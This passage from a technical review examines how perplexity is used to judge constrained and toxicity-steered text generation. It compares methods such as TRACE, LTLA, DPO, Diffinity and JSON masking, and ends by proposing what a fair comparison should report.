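The trade-off between constraint satisfaction and perplexity varies by method. LTLA represents the prefix more accurately than TRACE and reaches slightly lower toxicity than the sharper version of TRACE at the same perplexity. GeDi more than doubles perplexity but hardly reduces toxicity, so poor guidance can reduce fluency without improving constraint satisfaction much. Comparisons with the older methods are loose because Weng and colleagues took GeDi's and Quark's results from earlier papers.

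#### What DPO's low perplexity means

DPO matches TRACE on toxicity and has a lower perplexity than the unsteered model. Weng and colleagues regard perplexity this low as a sign of repetitive or unnatural text. Low perplexity alone wouldn't justify that conclusion, since exact conditioning can legitimately lower it, but they also found that DPO's continuations had lower entropy (39.52) than those of GPT-2 Large (52.06) or TRACE (52.54).

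With these figures, the identity gives a rough estimate of how far each method moved from the base model. The estimate assumes continuations of 20 to 32 tokens and entropy measured in nats, and it ignores the difference between GPT2-XL and the base model. Under these assumptions, TRACE's distance grew by 1 to 2 nats and DPO's by 7 to 9. DPO appears more fluent because its loss of variety lowers perplexity more than its greater distance raises it.

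Whether readers would mind is another matter. Weng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate sets of 25 continuations from Gemma-2B, a newer base model, on scales from 1 to 5:

| Method | Non-toxicity | Fluency | Diversity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, unsteered | 4.39 | 3.76 | 2.93 | 15.75 |
| DPO | 4.65 | 3.94 | 2.86 | 14.39 |
| TRACE | 4.69 | 3.72 | 2.94 | 17.68 |

The judge found DPO's text the most fluent, in agreement with perplexity, and only slightly less diverse. There is strong evidence that DPO lost variety, but much less that its text became unnatural. The evidence that Quark collapsed into repetition is weaker still, because its share of distinct three-word sequences was 0.84, close to the 0.86 measured without steering.

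#### Two constraints at once

Weng and colleagues also used TRACE to generate text that was both political and non-toxic. The unsteered model had a perplexity of 25.74 on these prompts. Enforcing non-toxicity alone raised it to 27.33, and enforcing political content alone raised it to 29.32. Enforcing both raised it to 29.71, less than the 30.9 expected if the two increases were additive. Steering more strongly towards political content raised perplexity to 32.78 and the average political score from 0.169 to 0.516.

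Adding the non-toxicity constraint raised perplexity by 1.59 for ordinary text but by only 0.39 for text already steered towards politics. Perhaps the political steering had already moved the text away from toxic continuations, but if so, only slightly, because steering towards politics alone barely reduced measured toxicity.

#### Long texts and near-certain captions

Yidou-Weng and colleagues repeated their toxicity test with continuations of 1,000 tokens. LTLA lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.369 to 0.156, and perplexity went from 13.74 to 13.65. Steering apparently no longer raised perplexity, much as expected from the table of text lengths. The unsteered model's perplexity was about half its value on short texts, so comparing perplexity between methods means little unless their outputs have similar lengths.

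The opposite happened with Qwen2-VL, a model that describes images. LTLA reduced the maximum toxicity of its captions from 0.249 to 0.188, but perplexity rose from 2.36 to 3.56. A model with a perplexity of 2.36 is fairly sure of each next word, so almost any change to its output raises perplexity noticeably. Diversity also rose slightly, from 0.45 to 0.48, which suggests that some of the increase in perplexity reflects more varied captions.

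### The cost of hard constraints

In the keyword tests by Yidou-Weng and colleagues, every output contained the required words, so no method could lower its perplexity by leaving them out. With sentences of up to 32 tokens, average perplexity was 36.00 for the standard hidden Markov model and 34.16 for the simplest version of LTLA, so better lookahead made the text slightly more natural with the same words included. The benefit wasn't consistent, however, because with a limit of 20 tokens the simplest version had higher perplexity than the standard model (41.99 versus 39.59).

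For outputs such as JSON, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, work out what masking costs at each step. Let $\alpha_t$ be the total probability that the base model gives to the permitted tokens at step $t$. Masking adds $\log(1/\alpha_t)$ to the KL divergence at that step, so over the whole text

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = E_q\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{1}{\alpha_t}\right]$$

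They call this the "projection tax". In the two-token example, all of it comes from the second token, where $\alpha$ is 0.01 after *a* and 0.5 after *b*. The tax equals $0.9\log 100 + 0.1\log 2 = 4.21$, the KL divergence in the table above.

Some of the increase is unavoidable. Exact conditioning would still add 2.83 here, and only the remaining 1.38 comes from masking's poor choice of first token. If a model would naturally begin "The answer is", any method that returns JSON has to force an improbable opening brace. This also makes perplexity a bad measure for structured output, since it penalizes the brace even though the brace's fluency doesn't matter. Scoring only the free-text fields would be more informative.

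#### Drafting first

Reddy and colleagues address this with Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding. The model first answers without any constraint, then writes the JSON version under a mask with that draft in its context. The draft lowers the tax by making the required tokens more probable. The minimum of $\log(1/p)$ still applies, but $p$ is now the base rate given both the prompt and the draft.

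On GSM8K, drafting raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama from 15.2% to 39.0%. In a test on summaries, a language-model judge preferred the drafted version about 80% of the time.

Reddy and colleagues tested whether masking itself lowers accuracy by comparing three set-ups on MATH500 with six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Asking for JSON in the prompt lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 points, and adding the mask lowered it by a further 9 to 28 points. They conclude that the mask's rescaling of probabilities is the main cause of the loss.

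Another possible cause is that the JSON object in their worked example has only one field, for the final answer, so a masked model has nowhere to write out its reasoning. A draft restores that space and also lowers the tax, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Adding a field for working to the masked version would separate them. With drafting, accuracy on MATH500 was also 4 to 19 points lower than with the plain, unconstrained prompt.

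### Diffusion models under formal rules

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, while a diffusion language model starts from noise or blanks and refines all positions of a text over many steps. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) enforces rules on one such diffusion model, PLAID. At each step, the paper's program, Diffinity, computes the probability that the current state would decode to a text that satisfies the rules, then follows the gradient of the logarithm of that probability. The calculation uses a finite automaton and treats the word positions as independent, so it needs no trained classifier.

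They compared Diffinity with masking on a stronger diffusion model, LLaDA, and on GPT-2 Large. The rules concerned ordinary English, such as having a given word at the start or two given words a set distance apart. Llama 3.1 8B measured perplexity, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated fluency from 0 to 100. For the constrained systems, both figures cover only outputs that satisfied the rule:

| System | Satisfaction rate | Perplexity | Judged fluency |
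|---|---|---|---|
| PLAID, unconstrained | – | 61.6 | 46.0 |
| PLAID with Diffinity | 92.9% | 60.0 | 35.8 |
| LLaDA, unconstrained | – | 23.9 | – |
| LLaDA with masking | 96–100% | 222.8 | 3–4 |
| GPT-2 Large with masking | 20.5% | 68–402, by type of rule | 37.2 |

LLaDA with masking satisfies nearly every rule, but its perplexity and judge scores both show that the text is badly degraded. The Diffinity results are less clear. Kim and colleagues correctly describe the increase in perplexity as virtually nonexistent, but judged fluency fell by ten points.

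Perplexity and judged fluency also diverged when Kim and colleagues strengthened the guidance. Perplexity improved from 73.6 to 60.0, while fluency fell from 39.4 to 35.8. They hypothesize that strong guidance prevents unstable paths that would need large corrections later. Stronger guidance might also produce more generic text, which would lower perplexity by reducing entropy. Diversity figures at each guidance strength would help to decide between these explanations.

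#### A bias in counting only successes

Measuring perplexity only on successful outputs prevents failures from improving a method's score, but it makes the averages harder to compare, because methods succeed on different tasks. PLAID has a simpler built-in form of guidance that can express some of the same rules as Diffinity. Successful outputs had an average perplexity of 55.65 with the built-in guidance and 60.27 with Diffinity. However, the built-in guidance satisfied the rules only 59.4% of the time, compared with 92.9% for Diffinity. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference in perplexity to this difference in success rate. Diffinity's average probably includes harder cases in which the built-in guidance seldom or never succeeded.

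In an extreme case, GPT-2 Large satisfied the rule in only one output in 200 when two words had to be a fixed distance apart. Those few outputs had a perplexity of 68.1, which reflects only the easiest cases. A fair comparison uses only tasks on which both methods succeeded and weights each task equally.

### Choices that change the number

#### The scoring model

If a model $r$ other than the base model does the scoring, the identity becomes

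$$-\sum_x q(x)\log r(x) = H(q) + D(q\,\|\,r)$$

When a separate model scores the text, perplexity measures distance from that scorer. A method could therefore lower its perplexity by moving away from its base model and towards the scorer. This could affect the SConE tests, which used a much larger model as the scorer. A strong scorer probably measures fluency better, but the base model's probabilities are needed to measure how far steering has moved the output from the base model. Reporting both perplexities would take little extra work.

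#### Averaging

The identity applies to the average of the log probabilities, which corresponds to the geometric mean of the texts' perplexities. Kim and colleagues report that mean. Weng and colleagues report the mean perplexity, which normally refers to the arithmetic mean, a measure sensitive to outliers. In the keyword tests of Yidou-Weng and colleagues, the standard hidden Markov model had an average perplexity of 36.00, but its worst sentence reached 1,569.51. One such sentence in a set of 1,000 adds about 1.5 to the arithmetic mean and only about 0.1 to the geometric mean.

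#### Truncation

Top-p and similar settings lower perplexity before any steering begins. In the two-token example, top-p at 0.9 keeps only *a* as the first token and only the other word as the second, so every text is "*a* and another word". Perplexity falls from 1.25 to 1.06, and best-of-N cannot succeed for any N. The effect is less extreme in real models, but methods are still comparable only under identical settings.

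### Perplexity and human readers

None of the tests of SConE, TRACE, LTLA or Diffinity includes human fluency ratings. An older experiment, *Constraints First* (Bonlarron, Kornprobst and colleagues, 2023), gives some idea of how well perplexity tracks human reading. It generated sentences for an eye test that measures reading speed. Each sentence needed exactly 59 characters and 9 to 15 simple words, and had to fit a box three lines high. The program found sentences that met all the rules, then ranked them by perplexity under GPT-2.

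Fourteen people read 30 French sentences from each of three sets. They read the low-perplexity sentences at 164 words a minute, about the same as the 162 for official test sentences. They read the high-perplexity sentences at 151, which was significantly slower. Perplexity therefore partly reflects how easily people read constrained text, though the experiment compared only the two ends of the ranking and had few readers.

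The ranking was much less reliable for individual sentences. The English sentence with the lowest perplexity, 17.9, breaks off after "the fact that she was in". The one with the highest, 224, is "So strange to be on the edge of my chin between his fingers", which is good enough to include. Among the French sentences, one about a policeman who puts a hand in his pocket and starts walking scored 23, and one about a hand in the pocket of torn jeans scored 42. Both are good sentences, but the second contains a less predictable detail.

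Bonlarron and colleagues found excellent sentences with perplexity above 30 and some strange ones between 15 and 30. They warn that another scoring model might give quite different values. For a developer, perplexity seems useful for detecting a severe failure such as LLaDA's 222.8, but unreliable for choosing between methods that differ by a point or two.

### What a fair comparison would report

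Reports of a satisfaction rate should include at least three other figures. The first is the perplexity of successful outputs on prompts where every method succeeded. Ordinary samples that happen to satisfy the constraint are a good reference, because they show how predictable such text is without steering. They are practical to collect unless ordinary samples very rarely satisfy the constraint.

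The second is diversity among those successes, measured on the same number of texts per prompt. The third is cost, in model runs or in time on the same hardware. For the two-token example, with N raised to 50 so that best-of-N nearly always succeeds, the report would look like this:

| Method | Satisfaction rate | Perplexity among successes | Entropy among successes | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
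| Best-of-50 | 95% | 5.10 | 0.43 | 100 |
| Exact conditioning | 100% | 5.10 | 0.43 | 2, plus the lookahead calculation |
| Masking | 100% | 9.67 | 0.33 | 2 |
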